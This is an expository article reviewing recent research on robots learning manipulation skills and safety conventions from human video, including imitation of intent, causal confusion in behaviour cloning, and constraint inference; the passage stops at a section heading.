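The egg-sorting robot already had the movements it needed. *Human-to-Robot Transfer via Bridging Representation and Action Space in VLAs* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot on a task where the movements were also new. The robot's own data for this experiment covered only picking things up and putting them down, and only the human recordings showed people opening and closing an air fryer. The robot was scored from 0 to 100 based on how much of the task it completed.

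Ordinary co-training on human and robot data scored zero. Putting human and robot movements into a common format also scored zero, although the robot scored 70.5 on a familiar pick-and-place task. In front of the air fryer, it sometimes made pick-and-place motions. A robot trained only on the human recordings scored 29. It followed the general pattern of the movement but misaligned its wrist or hand when making contact.

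Park and colleagues raised the score to 62.7 with a method called H2RB. It trains the network to locate the wrist and fingertips in every image, whether the hand belongs to a person or a robot. It also gives human and robot movements a shared code, with a separate decoder for each body. Feeding the written instruction back in throughout the part of the network that generates actions raised the score to 83.3. This suggests that even when people supply a new movement, the robot depends heavily on words to select it.

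The robot also picked up the speed of human movement. It moved at 7.4 centimetres per second, compared with 2.5 for a robot trained on 100 teleoperated demonstrations of the same tasks, and the two scored about equally well. Opening and closing the air fryer didn't require the extra speed, so the robot had copied something about how people act as well as the result. H2RB makes such copying easy because the decoder that produces the robot's commands was trained on human movements.

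Studies disagree about whether human video teaches robots new movements at all. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) reports that human video mainly made existing skills more robust, "rather than introducing new action execution capabilities". *MotionTrans* (2025) reports that robots performed movements that only people had demonstrated, provided that training also included robot data and covered a wide range of motions and tasks. The data may explain the difference. *VLA-JEPA* states that its human videos lacked useful information about the path of each action, whereas *MotionTrans* recorded people's movements with virtual-reality equipment.

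#### Video of ordinary cooking

The people in these recordings often adapted their behavior to suit the robot. Kareer and colleagues, for instance, asked them to keep their hands in view and repeat each task as a robot operator would. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (Li, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) instead used 532 videos of people cooking naturally. Because several cameras had filmed each scene, the researchers could reconstruct about 28 hours of accurate hand positions.

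They tested a robot arm on six tasks, including stacking, pulling and pouring, with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. With 150 robot demonstrations per task, adding the cooking videos raised the average success rate from 12% to about 42%. With 500 demonstrations, the gain was smaller, from 54% to 66%. The videos didn't show the tested tasks, so the robot must have learned something more general than a rule like the one for the eggs, about seeing objects or moving around them.

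The table shows how much depended on the details, using the smaller amount of robot data.

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Robot data only | 12.0% |
| Cooking videos, with separate action encoders and decoders for people and robots | 41.5% |
| The same, with shared action encoders and decoders | 17.5% |
| The same as the second row, with each image compressed into a single vector | 14.7% |
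| Compressed images, plus a penalty that pushes human and robot representations together | 16.6% |
| Hand positions estimated from a single camera | 24.7% |
| 145 hours of laboratory recordings (EgoDex) instead of cooking | 19.4% |

Making the network treat human and robot movements as the same removed most of the benefit. People cooking naturally don't move like robot arms, so a network with no separate parts for each body has to compromise between them. The fifth row's low score can't be blamed on its penalty, however, because that method also compresses the images, and compression alone did slightly worse.

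Li and colleagues also looked at how the robot failed without human video, to find out whether the videos improved its movements or only its vision. In five of the six tasks, the robot always got close to the object and then missed by a few centimetres. In the settings they examined, human video raised success on those five tasks from 29% to 83%, and they conclude that it improved the robot's fine movements. However, they chose settings in which human video helped significantly, which exaggerates the gap. A robot may also miss by a few centimetres because it misjudges where the object is, and better vision would fix that. The sixth task, pouring, was inconclusive because the robot often didn't reach the object.

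Their noise experiment is better evidence that movement mattered. They added errors to the recorded hand positions but left the images unchanged. On two tasks, average success fell from 48% with accurate positions to 30% with moderate errors and 20% with large ones. If the videos had helped only by showing the robot more kitchens, these errors should have reduced success less.

#### Copying only where the wrist goes

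Accurate hand positions are useful, but some parts of a human movement may be worth leaving out. A person can open a microwave with one hooked finger, while a robot with a two-jaw gripper has to turn its wrist until the jaws fit the handle. *Translation as a Bridging Action* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore discards the human wrist's rotation and keeps only its path through space.

Researchers tested a two-armed robot on 15 tasks such as opening a drawer, hanging up a mug and unplugging a charger. The robot's own data was about 72 hours of picking up objects and putting them into containers. For each of the 15 tasks, people supplied three hours of recordings in which they held their hands like grippers. The robot succeeded in 15 of 120 trials (12.5%) with the position and rotation of the human wrist, and in 27 (22.5%) with position alone. Pretraining on roughly 600 hours of human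 wrist paths raised the latter rate to 38.3%.

The robot had to learn from its own data how a wrist path relates to a full arm movement. When Chen and colleagues stopped training it to predict wrist paths on robot recordings, success fell from 38.3% to 12.5%. The human recordings helped the robot determine where to move the gripper, and its own data helped it get there at a usable angle.

Its failures fit this division. With the straw and the drawer, the robot often showed what the researchers call "clear task intent" but failed to grip the straw firmly or turn its wrist far enough to pull the drawer. An adult watching it would no doubt infer what it was trying to do, as with Meltzoff's experimenter, whose hand kept slipping off the dumbbell. But a policy that had learned only where wrists go near straws and cups would look just as purposeful, so establishing a goal would require seeing what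 the robot tries after its first grip fails.

#### Keeping the conditions for success

Instead of a path, a robot could take from human video the conditions under which an action works. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Causal Transfer from Human Videos to Robot Manipulation*, illustrate this with a bowl that someone moves into a drawer. In their simplified model,

*D* = *B* ∧ *G* and *Y* = *D* ∧ *O*

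where ∧ means "and". The bowl travels with the hand (*D*) if the hand makes the movement (*B*) and the grip holds (*G*). It reaches the drawer (*Y*) if it travels with the hand and the opening is clear (*O*). A robot that matches only the final position might ignore the grip or the opening, and get the right result only while both happen to be fine. Zhang and colleagues therefore select conditions that are together enough to produce the result in the current situation, and require that changing them could change the result.

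This is a useful description of understanding a task, but the system gets very little of that understanding from human video. The researchers specify the possible conditions and their relations in advance, and train the network to recognise them from robot demonstrations. They use human video only to pretrain the network to classify actions. On one simulated benchmark, this pretraining raised the success rate from 92.8% to 94.0%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared when they shuffled the frames of each video. A real robot succeeded in 153 of 200 trials with the complete system and 137 without it. That difference could be due to chance, and the test doesn't isolate the effect of human video.

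The selection rule would also tend to discard precautions, such as keeping a mug clear of a laptop, because the mug can reach the far end of the table without them.

### What overlapping representations show

To explain why human video helps only after broad pretraining, Kareer and colleagues propose that diverse pretraining produces internal representations that don't depend on the body doing the task. These representations are the numbers that a network computes from its input. The researchers fed human and robot recordings of the same tasks into their models and plotted the resulting representations with t-SNE, which tries to place similar items close together on a flat chart. Without pretraining, the human and robot points formed separate groups. With more pretraining the groups overlapped, and the models with more overlap also benefited more from human video.

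The overlap suggests that the model processes recordings of a person and a robot in similar ways, which would allow training on one to affect behaviour with the other. But any of several similarities between the recordings could produce the overlap, even if the model has no representation of the intended result. Both show eggs and cartons, both come with similar instructions, and in both an egg moves from a bowl to a carton.

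H2RB is an example of how alignment can help without a shared goal. Its training aligns human and robot data using wrist and fingertip positions and the statistics of the movement codes. The part that aligns the codes does not use any information about whether the air fryer ends up open. When Park and colleagues added this part, the measured gap between human and robot codes fell from 3.81 to 1.53, and the air-fryer score rose from 49.7 to 62.7.

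Two-dimensional charts can also make representations look more alike than they are. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied robots trained on both simulated and real data. The representations of the two kinds of data overlapped in the charts, yet a small classifier could tell them apart with almost 100% accuracy. This difference was useful to the robot because a movement that works in simulation may need adjusting in reality.

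In most of Lei and colleagues' experiments, closer alignment went with higher success (correlations were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8). However, the relationship could reverse when the two settings looked alike but differed in their physics. They argue that the best representations are close enough to share knowledge but distinct enough to allow different actions. They note that they did not examine what the representations contain or study human video in detail.

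A better test for a shared goal would vary the goal and the movement separately. Suppose one person is filmed putting a white egg in the left carton because white eggs go there, and a second person makes the same movement because they are filling the left carton first. A viewer could tell the two goals apart by looking at the eggs already in the cartons. A third person sorts the eggs by colour using tongs. If the network represents the goal, it should represent the first video more like the third than the second. The experimenter would then need to alter the network's representation of the goal and check whether the robot puts the egg somewhere else, because a network can represent something without using it to choose an action.

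## What does a robot do when the demonstrated movement no longer fits the goal?

A robot could more or less repeat the movements of the people filmed sorting eggs and opening an air fryer. But repeating the movement isn't always possible. Someone who has watched a friend steep a tea bag but has only matcha powder can still make a hot drink, but has to stir instead of dunking.

Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, tested robots on mismatches of this kind. The robot gets a video of a person doing a task and then has to do the task in its own scene, which differs from the filmed one to one of four degrees. If the person steeps a tea bag, the levels are:

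- Level 0: the same objects in the same places, so the robot can repeat the movement
- Level 1: the same objects in different places, with the tea bag in front of the robot and not to its right
- Level 2: a different object of the same kind, here loose tea leaves
- Level 3: an object of a different kind that serves the same purpose, here matcha powder, which the robot has to mix and not steep

The researchers don't tell the robot which level it faces. For training, they collected about 11,700 pairs of real recordings. Each pair has one video of a person and one of a teleoperated two-armed robot doing the same task. They also collected about 10,000 pairs with a simulated robot. They tested nine models in simulation, in fifteen variants, and four of the nine on a real robot. Three of those four take the video as input: XSkill, which looks for skills that human and robot recordings have in common,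 and two standard imitation methods, ACT and Diffusion Policy. The fourth, π0.5, takes written instructions, so the researchers gave it a detailed caption of the video instead.

Ten volunteers judged whether the real robot's attempts succeeded. They watched the human video next to two robot attempts, without knowing which models had made the attempts or which level they were looking at. They marked each attempt as a success, a partial success or a failure, rated it from 0 to 10 as an imitation, and said which of the two they preferred. Several volunteers judged each attempt, but the study doesn't report how often they agreed.

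The table shows the share of attempts that fully succeeded on five tasks that were not in pretraining, after the robots trained on ten robot demonstrations of each task. Each model made 75 attempts per level.

| Model | Level 0 (same scene) | Level 1 (objects moved) | Level 2 (same kind of object) | Level 3 (different kind of object) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, with captions | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
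| XSkill | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| ACT | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

These robots succeed about as often when the objects move, so they weren't simply replaying a path. They succeed less often when they have to use a different kind of object. Zhou and colleagues call this sort of substitution "the decisive barrier to intent-level imitation".

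### Is intent really the barrier?

Each average covers 300 attempts, so luck in individual attempts is unlikely to explain the drop from Level 2 to Level 3. But those attempts cover only five tasks, with one substitute object for each. If two of the substitutes were awkward enough to cut success on their tasks by 25 percentage points each, they would account for the whole drop.

The robots also had less to infer than the tea example suggests. Every level included the same amount of robot data, so the robots had already trained on recordings of a robot using the substitute. They could have learned to use it by behaviour cloning, without working out what the person in the video was trying to achieve.

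If inferring the purpose were the main difficulty, it should matter most for robots that have no demonstrations of the task. Zhou and colleagues also tested four models on the real robot without any training on the five new tasks. The models averaged 0.21 at Level 0, 0.21 at Level 1, 0.17 at Level 2 and 0.22 at Level 3. These low rates could hide a small difference between levels, but there is no sign that Level 3 was especially hard.

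There is little sign of one in simulation either. After training on ten demonstrations, the simulated robots averaged 0.58, 0.55, 0.37 and 0.54 at Levels 0 to 3. The score dipped at Level 2 because the simulated version of that level also switched which arm had to do the work. The researchers explain the Level 3 result by saying that a simulated robot can often handle the substitute much as it handled the original, whereas a real substitute differs in weight, shape and the grip it needs. This is plausible, but it counts against their conclusion, because working out that matcha can replace tea is no easier in a simulator. If only the real robot struggles, the problem is more likely to be handling the substitute than choosing it.

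π0.5 provides a more direct check, because its captions stated the person's intent. Its success rate still fell from 0.37 at Level 2 to 0.28 at Level 3. That difference is small enough to be chance, and the captions also described the person's movements, which would have been poor guidance for using a different object. Still, supplying the intent clearly didn't solve the problem.

Much of the average fall comes from XSkill. The other three models averaged 0.38, 0.36, 0.33 and 0.29, declining gradually rather than collapsing at Level 3. On five tasks that the robots had pretrained on, the pattern reversed, and XSkill slipped only from 0.63 to 0.57 between Levels 2 and 3 while the other three fell from about 0.51 to 0.33. If a general inability to infer intent caused the fall, it should not shift from one model to another when the tasks change.

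The training method may also have limited the models' performance. Zhou and colleagues froze the parts that process the video or the caption and trained only the part that produces actions. This made it practical to compare so many models, but a frozen image encoder may not pick out the features that make a substitute usable. In early runs, unfreezing these parts improved the caption-based and video-based models by similar amounts. The researchers don't say whether it helped more at some levels than at others.

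Some failures look like mistakes about the goal. When the robots had to return a remote control to a box but were given a substitute container, they often grasped the remote but sometimes put it down in the wrong place. In other attempts they didn't lift it high enough or let go before reaching the container, which look like failures of skill. Many failures elsewhere in the study also came from problems with physical contact, such as a gripper closing too early or a thin spoon slipping.

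Each task has a single human video, used for all four levels, so no robot watched a person use the substitute. Adding a video of the substitute would help to separate the explanations. Suppose one robot watches someone mix matcha, another watches someone steep tea, and both then have to mix matcha. If they fail equally often, the difficulty is in handling the powder. If the robot that watched matcha being mixed does much better, the other probably failed to carry the purpose over from tea to matcha.

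### Is it better to show a robot the video or describe it?

Robots do much worse without robot demonstrations of the task. Averaged over the four levels, the best model in simulation succeeded in 13% of trials on new tasks, and the best model on the real robot, XSkill, succeeded in 29%. The abstract's claim that every model scored below 13% applies only to simulation. Software scored the simulated trials and volunteers scored the real ones, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

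On the real robot, the models that received the video benefited from more pretraining. Going from 15 to 45 pretraining tasks raised XSkill's success on new tasks from 0.24 to 0.33, while π0.5, which received captions instead, stayed at about 0.04. Poor captions probably don't explain this result, since replacing them with descriptions written entirely by people changed π0.5's success on familiar simulated tasks by only 0.01. But π0.5 differs from XSkill in much more than its input, and in new tasks its arm often shook or closed its gripper too soon.

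*Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared video with captions using the same underlying model, π0.5. Its benchmark, RoboReel, has ten tabletop tasks, such as closing a drawer or stacking three cups. Six people performed the tasks on camera, and a simulated robot arm then had to do them with digital copies of the objects, or close matches for the drawer and toaster. One version of the model got 32 frames of the video and the same instruction every time, "complete the task". Another got only an instruction that a vision-language model had written after watching the video.

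The researchers also tried choosing frames that were either evenly spaced or concentrated around key moments, such as the hand touching an object. The table shows average success across the ten tasks, with and without unrelated objects, such as a banana or a soda can, on the work surface.

| Unrelated objects | Video, evenly spaced frames | Video, frames near key moments | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
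| None | 51% | 50% | 19% |
| In training and testing | 44% | 44% | 16% |
| In testing only | 24% | 31% | 11% |

The video versions did much better than the caption version, but the comparison favors video. Gu and colleagues retrained the vision-language part of the video versions but froze it in the caption version. They also trained the caption version for fewer steps on smaller batches, so the video versions processed more than three times as many training examples. They mention a version trained on expert-written instructions, which could have shown whether poor captions caused the gap, but report no results for it.

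Even if video led to better results in a fair comparison, that wouldn't establish that the robot had understood the person's purpose, because a video also shows where the hand went. RoboReel's scoring doesn't distinguish understanding the purpose from following the hand. A cube counts as pushed if it ends up at least five centimetres from where it started, in any direction, and a drawer counts as closed once the robot has pushed it halfway in.

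One method in the study seemed to learn the movement without learning the result it was meant to produce. It trained only on the tracked motion of human hands and objects. It was good at pushing the cube and closing the drawer, where an error of a few centimetres hardly matters, but poor at tasks that required a precise grasp. It never succeeded on the other five tasks, although the arm often headed for the right object.

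Zhou and colleagues tested whether robots use the demonstration at all by replacing it with a video of an unrelated task and leaving the simulated robot's scene unchanged. Diffusion Policy's success rate on the original task fell from 0.67 to zero. ACT's fell from 0.81 to 0.30, so it used the video too, but in almost a third of trials it still did the task the scene suggested, despite the video.

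### What if the person fails?

At every level of the Imitator Game, the video shows the result the person wanted, even if the robot has to reach it with other objects. A robot could therefore work from the visible result, as an emulator does. It couldn't do this in a failed-attempt test, where the intended result is never shown. Zhou and colleagues cite Meltzoff's failed-attempt experiment as an inspiration for their benchmark, but neither they nor Gu and colleagues report a test in which the person fails.

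A robot trained in the usual way may never learn from a failed attempt, because engineers tend to remove failures from the training data. In *Evaluation-Guided Demonstration Refinement for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) won a competition in fine manipulation with a separately trained copy of π0.5 for each of five simulated tasks. They trained only on successful demonstrations. To teach the robot to recover from mistakes, they set up some failures, such as a grip on the wrong part of a bottle, and recorded the recovery. They left out the movements that led to the failure, because a policy trained by imitation would have learned to make the mistake as well as to correct it.

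A robot version of Meltzoff's experiment would need to keep the failed attempts in the demonstrations. It would also need the start-and-end control, because a robot that completes the act might just be relying on what it learned in pretraining about what people do with a cylinder and some beads.

### Why does cloning copy pauses and detours?

Behaviour cloning gives every moment of every recording the same weight. If a person reaches for a mug, hesitates for a second and then picks it up, a video at 30 frames per second contains 30 examples in which the correct action is to keep still. A policy that goes straight for the mug is therefore counted as wrong on all 30.

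The robot may handle the pause worse than the person did. The person eventually decides to move, but the camera image stays the same throughout the pause, so the policy is trained on 30 examples of keeping still and one of moving, all with the same image. If the policy has to predict a single action, it minimises its squared error by moving at 1/31 of the person's speed. If it outputs probabilities instead, it learns to keep still with probability 30/31 at each step. The robot then waits for 30 steps on average, like the person, but occasionally for more than 100.

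Whether a robot copies the tap on the mug or the detour around the laptop depends on how common each is in the demonstrations. If three people in ten tap the mug with a spoon before lifting it, a policy that fits the data perfectly will tap it in three attempts out of ten, and a policy that always picks the most common action will never tap it. The training objective doesn't measure what a step achieves, so a useless step is as likely to be copied as an equally common useful one.

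Engineers therefore sometimes remove needless steps by hand. In two of the competition's five tasks, grasping a particular part of a bottle and fitting letters into slots, Zheng and colleagues found unnecessary pauses and repeated approaches in the demonstrations. They shortened these passages or replanned the movements before training. Their entry scored 96.66 out of 100, and the runner-up scored 94.71. The team changed other parts of the training at the same time, so it's unclear how much the trimming helped. Software generated some of the demonstrations, so the pauses weren't necessarily a human habit.

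The team kept "the motions needed to finish the task", which is a sensible rule for a competition. But applying it to video of someone carrying coffee would remove both the hesitation and the detour around the laptop.

Deciding which slow movements are needless also takes some knowledge of the task. In the bottle task, the object tended to slip as the robot began to lift it. Zheng and colleagues shortened the hesitation but made the lift more gradual while the gripper was closing. They could tell that moving slowly wasted time at one point and prevented a slip at another. A cloned policy cannot make that judgement.

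### Mistaking an effect for a cause

Giving a robot memory can make the problem with pauses worse, even though the robot could then keep track of how long it had been waiting. People mostly continue what they were doing from one thirtieth of a second to the next, so a policy that remembers its last action can predict a recording very well by repeating it. Such a policy tends not to start moving again once it has stopped.

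de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, described the general problem. They imagined a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that learns from images of the road and the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly by watching the light. When it drives the car itself, it waits for the light before it brakes, and the light never comes on. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and it drives well.

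De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier experiments on simulated driving. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator's actions better than one that didn't, but it drove worse. It covered 145 units of distance, while the other network covered 269, and it had 6.5 collisions rather than 3.4. In their own experiments on simple control tasks and video games, they added the demonstrator's previous action to the input. The resulting policies still predicted unseen demonstrations almost perfectly, but they either needed many more demonstrations to perform well or never did.

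Prediction error on held-out recordings is therefore a poor guide to whether a robot has learned the right thing. EgoScale found that error on unseen human video fell steadily as the amount of training video increased. That result alone is weak evidence that the robot learned the right thing, so EgoScale was right to test on a real robot as well.

De Haan and colleagues proposed a two-stage remedy. They first train a single policy that can act on any subset of its inputs, by hiding inputs at random during training. They then look for the subset that the demonstrator was using, with the help of information that isn't in the recordings. They either ask an expert what to do in situations where the candidate policies disagree, or try the candidates out and see which earns the most reward.

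#### Newer remedies

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion in Observations* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to a simulated robot that had to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. The same six irrelevant cubes lay in the same places in every training recording. An ordinary ACT policy succeeded in 89% of trials with those cubes present and in 23% without them. In the trials without them, it still touched the red cube 87% of the time but usually failed to lift it or hand it over.

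The modified version, Causal-ACT, learns with random parts of the image representation hidden, then searches for the selection of parts that earns the most reward. It succeeded in 82% of trials without the extra cubes. Varying the training scenes worked at least as well, at 91%, when the number of extra cubes ranged evenly from one to six. When there were always six extra cubes and only their colours and positions varied, the success rate was 34%. As with the coin at the end of the level, the training had to vary the right feature, in this case the number of cubes.

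Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, ask the demonstrator for help instead. They give the example of a robot learning to pick up a coffee cup that always has a bowl beside it. If the cup is at position *c* along the counter and the bowl is always 20 centimetres to its left, at *b* = *c* − 20, the robot can aim for

(1 − *w*)*c* + *w*(*b* + 20)

with any value of *w*, and it will find the cup in every recording. At *w* = 0 it goes by the cup, and at *w* = 1 it goes by the bowl. If someone then moves the bowl 30 centimetres, the robot misses the cup by 30*w* centimetres. More recordings don't help to fix *w* as long as the bowl stays beside the cup.

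In CIVIL, the demonstrator sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter and describes what to look at, for example "pick up the cup". Software hides the rest of the image while the robot learns its policy. A second stage of training teaches the robot to extract the same information from the full image, so it no longer needs the markers or descriptions. Dai and colleagues report that robots trained this way did better than several alternatives, especially in new situations. Attaching the markers took people less than 15 seconds.

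How each remedy determines what matters would affect whether the robot keeps a precaution. Causal-ACT keeps whatever raises the reward. If the reward is only for delivering the mug, nothing in it would make the search keep the laptop in view. An expert who answered questions about particular scenes would still go round the laptop, and a demonstrator using CIVIL could mark it as important. But these methods need someone to answer the questions or attach the markers, and the people in ordinary video did neither.

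### A robot that copies only unexplained detours

A robot could also try to work out for itself whether a detour was necessary. In *Rational imitation for robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) describe a system they built to do this, modelled on the infants who copied a head touch more often when the adult's hands were free. They tested it on two small humanoid robots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. One robot walked to a goal, and the other observed its path and then made its own way there.

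The imitator begins by planning the path that it would have taken in the demonstrator's place, given the same obstacles. It then compares the costs of the two paths:

Δ*E* = |*E*(observed path) − *E*(planned path)| · *S*

Here *E* is the estimated energy cost, for which the researchers used path length. *S* can give less weight to parts of the demonstration that are less noticeable because of a striking result, but they set it to 1 throughout. If Δ*E* is below a threshold, the obstacles explain the path, and the imitator stores only the final goal. Otherwise, it adds the midpoint of the observed path as an intermediate goal and plans again, then adds the quarter points, and so on until the costs roughly match.

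When the demonstrator took a detour through open space, the imitator copied it by walking to the midpoint first. When obstacles forced the demonstrator to go around them, the imitator went straight to the goal from its own starting place. In another condition, the researchers programmed the demonstrator to follow the open-space detour but put obstacles in the direct path. The imitator ignored the detour, even though the obstacles weren't the reason for it. The system thus responds to whether the situation could explain an action, even if the demonstrator's actual reason was different. Gergely's teleological stance works the same way.

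The system can also improve its behavior by copying. In a second experiment, the imitator's own planner ignored part of the arena, so its usual route was too long. After it watched the demonstrator walk straight to the goal, the difference in cost led it to copy the shorter path. The formula uses the absolute difference, so a path with a surprisingly low cost prompts copying just as one with a surprisingly high cost does.

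How this system would move the mug depends on what its planner counts as an obstacle. If the planner keeps liquids away from laptops, the laptop accounts for the detour. The robot then stores only the far end of the table, and when someone moves the laptop, it plans a new route around it. But in that case an engineer has already programmed in the precaution. If the planner considers only collisions, the arm could have passed safely above the laptop, so avoiding obstacles doesn't account for the detour. The robot therefore copies the detour by going through its midpoint, where the laptop now stands.

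### The same behaviour as over-imitation, with a different cause

Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that their model also explains over-imitation in children. A child who sees an adult do something needlessly laborious can't be sure the extra effort is needless, and trying it is one way to find out. As support, they note that infants who copy the head touch usually switch on the lamp by hand first, so they can compare the two. The model predicts that rearranging a series of pointless actions shouldn't affect how much children copy, and that surprisingly easy methods should prompt as much copying as surprisingly laborious ones. The researchers proposed experiments to test these predictions but didn't run them.

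This account resembles Whiten's view that children copy first and drop the unnecessary steps later. Both have trouble explaining why some children rate a step as silly, copy it anyway and then correct a puppet for leaving it out. A child who was only testing the step would have no reason to object when someone else skipped it.

A cloned policy that taps the mug before lifting it would look much like a four-year-old with the transparent box. The policy taps because the recordings contain taps, and leaving them out would raise its training error. It isn't exploring what it loses by tapping, trying to please anyone or following what it takes to be a custom. The recordings and the training error fully explain the tap for a single policy trained on a fixed set of recordings, but psychologists still disagree about why the children copy unnecessary steps.

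These different causes should lead to behaviour that an experimenter could tell apart. Children may copy a useless step after seeing it once, and how much they copy depends on how an adult presents the activity and who is in the room. How much a cloned policy copies should instead depend on how often the step appears in similar training scenes. It would respond to an onlooker only if the people in its recordings had behaved differently when someone was watching.

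Accidents should distinguish learning goals from copying movements even more clearly. The toddlers in the failed-attempt experiments rarely copied the adult's slip of the hand, but a cloned policy would copy a common slip as readily as a deliberate tap. It would also take precautions only as often as the people it learned from. If people in the recordings carry coffee over a laptop three times in ten, a policy that faithfully reproduces their behaviour will do so equally often.

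## Can a robot learn safety conventions by watching people?

Bernt Børnich, chief executive of 1X Technologies, which makes the household robot NEO, thinks robots should learn norms as people do, from those around them. On NVIDIA's podcast he said that if robots are to be careful around a pet or hold a door open for an elderly person, "they have to live and learn among us". People do pick up norms by living among others, but they learn by being told off as well as by watching.

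A robot that watches people might gain any of three abilities without the others. Its behaviour might match a convention, as when it carries the mug round the laptop. It might recognise a breach, and flag another robot that swings coffee over a keyboard. Or it might have a standard that it applies to situations nobody has filmed, and keep a dripping vase away from a fuse box. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) similarly separates identifying a norm, detecting a violation and deciding whether to comply, though for software agents.

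Video is better evidence for some safety conventions than for others. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) defines a norm as an instruction that enough people in a community follow and enough of them demand that others follow. Customers at a coffee shop demand that others queue, but not that they put milk in their coffee, even though many people do. On video, both look like things that most customers do, so Malle and colleagues call learning from observation alone misleading.

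However, a robot can learn to keep a mug away from a laptop without knowing what people demand of each other, as long as it works out what the person was avoiding.

### Inferring a rule from a detour

Constraint inference uses a demonstrator's behaviour to work out what they were avoiding. Detours count as evidence because they take extra effort. If someone who generally prefers short routes keeps taking a long one, a constraint probably rules out the short one.

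Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a calculation. Suppose there are two ways to carry the mug, a direct path over the laptop of length 4 and a detour of length 6. Suppose also that the person chooses each path with a probability proportional to exp(−length). With no rule in force, the probability of the detour is

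*e*⁻⁶ / (*e*⁻⁴ + *e*⁻⁶) ≈ 0.12

If a rule forbids the direct path, the detour is the only option left, so its probability is 1. Without the rule, the probability of three detours in a row is about 0.0017. Three short films that each show a detour are therefore about 590 times as probable with the rule as without it.

That figure depends on how strongly the person prefers short paths. If the preference is half as strong, so that the probabilities are proportional to exp(−length/2), the same three films favour the rule by only 51 to 1, and if it is twice as strong, by about 172,000 to 1. An observer has to estimate the strength of the preference from the person's other behaviour.

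The 590 to 1 also compares the rule only with having no explanation at all. Other explanations fit the films just as well.

| Explanation | Probability of three detours | Most likely path after the laptop moves onto the detour |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, only a preference for short paths | 0.0017 | Direct |
| The person won't carry coffee over a laptop | 1 | Direct |
| The person habitually moves that way | 1 | The old detour, over the laptop |
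| The person's shoulder won't allow the direct path | 1 | The old detour, over the laptop |

The three films can't distinguish the last three rows, so an observer has to choose between them using prior beliefs. Suppose the observer ignores the shoulder and starts out giving the habit a 5% chance, the rule a 1% chance and no reason a 94% chance. After three detours, the habit is at 81%, the rule at 16% and no reason at about 3%. The films have made it unlikely that the person had no reason, but the habit is still five times as likely as the rule.

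A video with the laptop moved would distinguish the rule from the habit. That video alone couldn't distinguish the rule from a preference for short paths, since both now predict the direct route, so the observer needs videos of both arrangements.

The table includes the shoulder because an agent's body often shapes its path. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) studies robots that carry objects together when one of them has a hidden physical limit, such as a joint that can't turn past a certain angle or speed. The demonstrations contain no obstacles, so any odd movement comes from the robot's body. A kitchen always has obstacles, so an odd movement there could come from an obstacle or from the body.

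A robot can learn constraints much better when an experimenter can choose what to film next. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes a method that maintains an estimate of the unknown constraint and uses it to pick the start and end points of the next demonstration. This recovered constraints more accurately than choosing those points at random. But someone has to perform each new demonstration, which isn't possible with a collection of existing video.

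### Sixteen people walking round an obstacle

Scobee and Sastry tested their method on sixteen volunteers, who walked to a fixed spot around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into squares one foot across. They used other recordings of people walking through the same space when it was empty to estimate how strongly walkers prefer short routes. The software then had to work out from the volunteers' paths alone which squares were off limits.

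It found the obstacle. It didn't mark every square the obstacle covered, but it marked enough to make walking through the rest unlikely. It also marked three empty squares.

False alarms of this kind are hard to avoid, because forbidding more always makes the recorded paths more probable. An explanation scores higher in the formula when it rules out more of the paths the person might have taken but didn't, so without a limit the software would forbid everything that nobody did on film. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one small constraint at a time, starting with whichever rules out the most expected paths, and stop when the next one improves the fit too little. In a simulated nine-by-nine grid, a stricter stopping point and more demonstrations both reduced the number of false constraints.

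The method missed a rule in the same grid that forbade moving diagonally up and to the left, away from the goal. Hardly anyone heading for the goal would have made that move, so its absence from the recordings was no evidence of a rule. Some of the most important safety rules also forbid things that people are seldom tempted to do. For example, people have little reason to rest a hot pan on a baby's blanket, so even a million hours of video would look much the same whether or not they had a rule against it.

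Later researchers have relaxed some of the method's assumptions. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) built on the formula. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extended it to actions with uncertain results and added an estimate of how much risk the demonstrator tolerates. Someone carrying a full mug might trip, so how far they stay from the laptop depends partly on how much risk they accept.

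*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that different combinations of a reward and a constraint can explain the same behaviour, just as different rewards can. Most methods deal with this by assuming that the reward is known. For the mug, that means telling the software that the person wants a short path to the far end of the table. If the person took a longer route because they wanted to walk past the window, the software would wrongly attribute it to a prohibition.

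The survey also describes a test based on recordings of ordinary drivers on German motorways. The software has to recover limits such as a top speed of 40 metres per second and a gap of at least 20 metres between cars. But the survey's example of merging traffic suggests that no single gap is right. Drivers can safely leave less room in slow, dense traffic and need more in bad weather. Similarly, the distance a robot learned from people walking on a crowded platform would be wrong for an empty corridor.

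### From a video of pouring to a robot that pours

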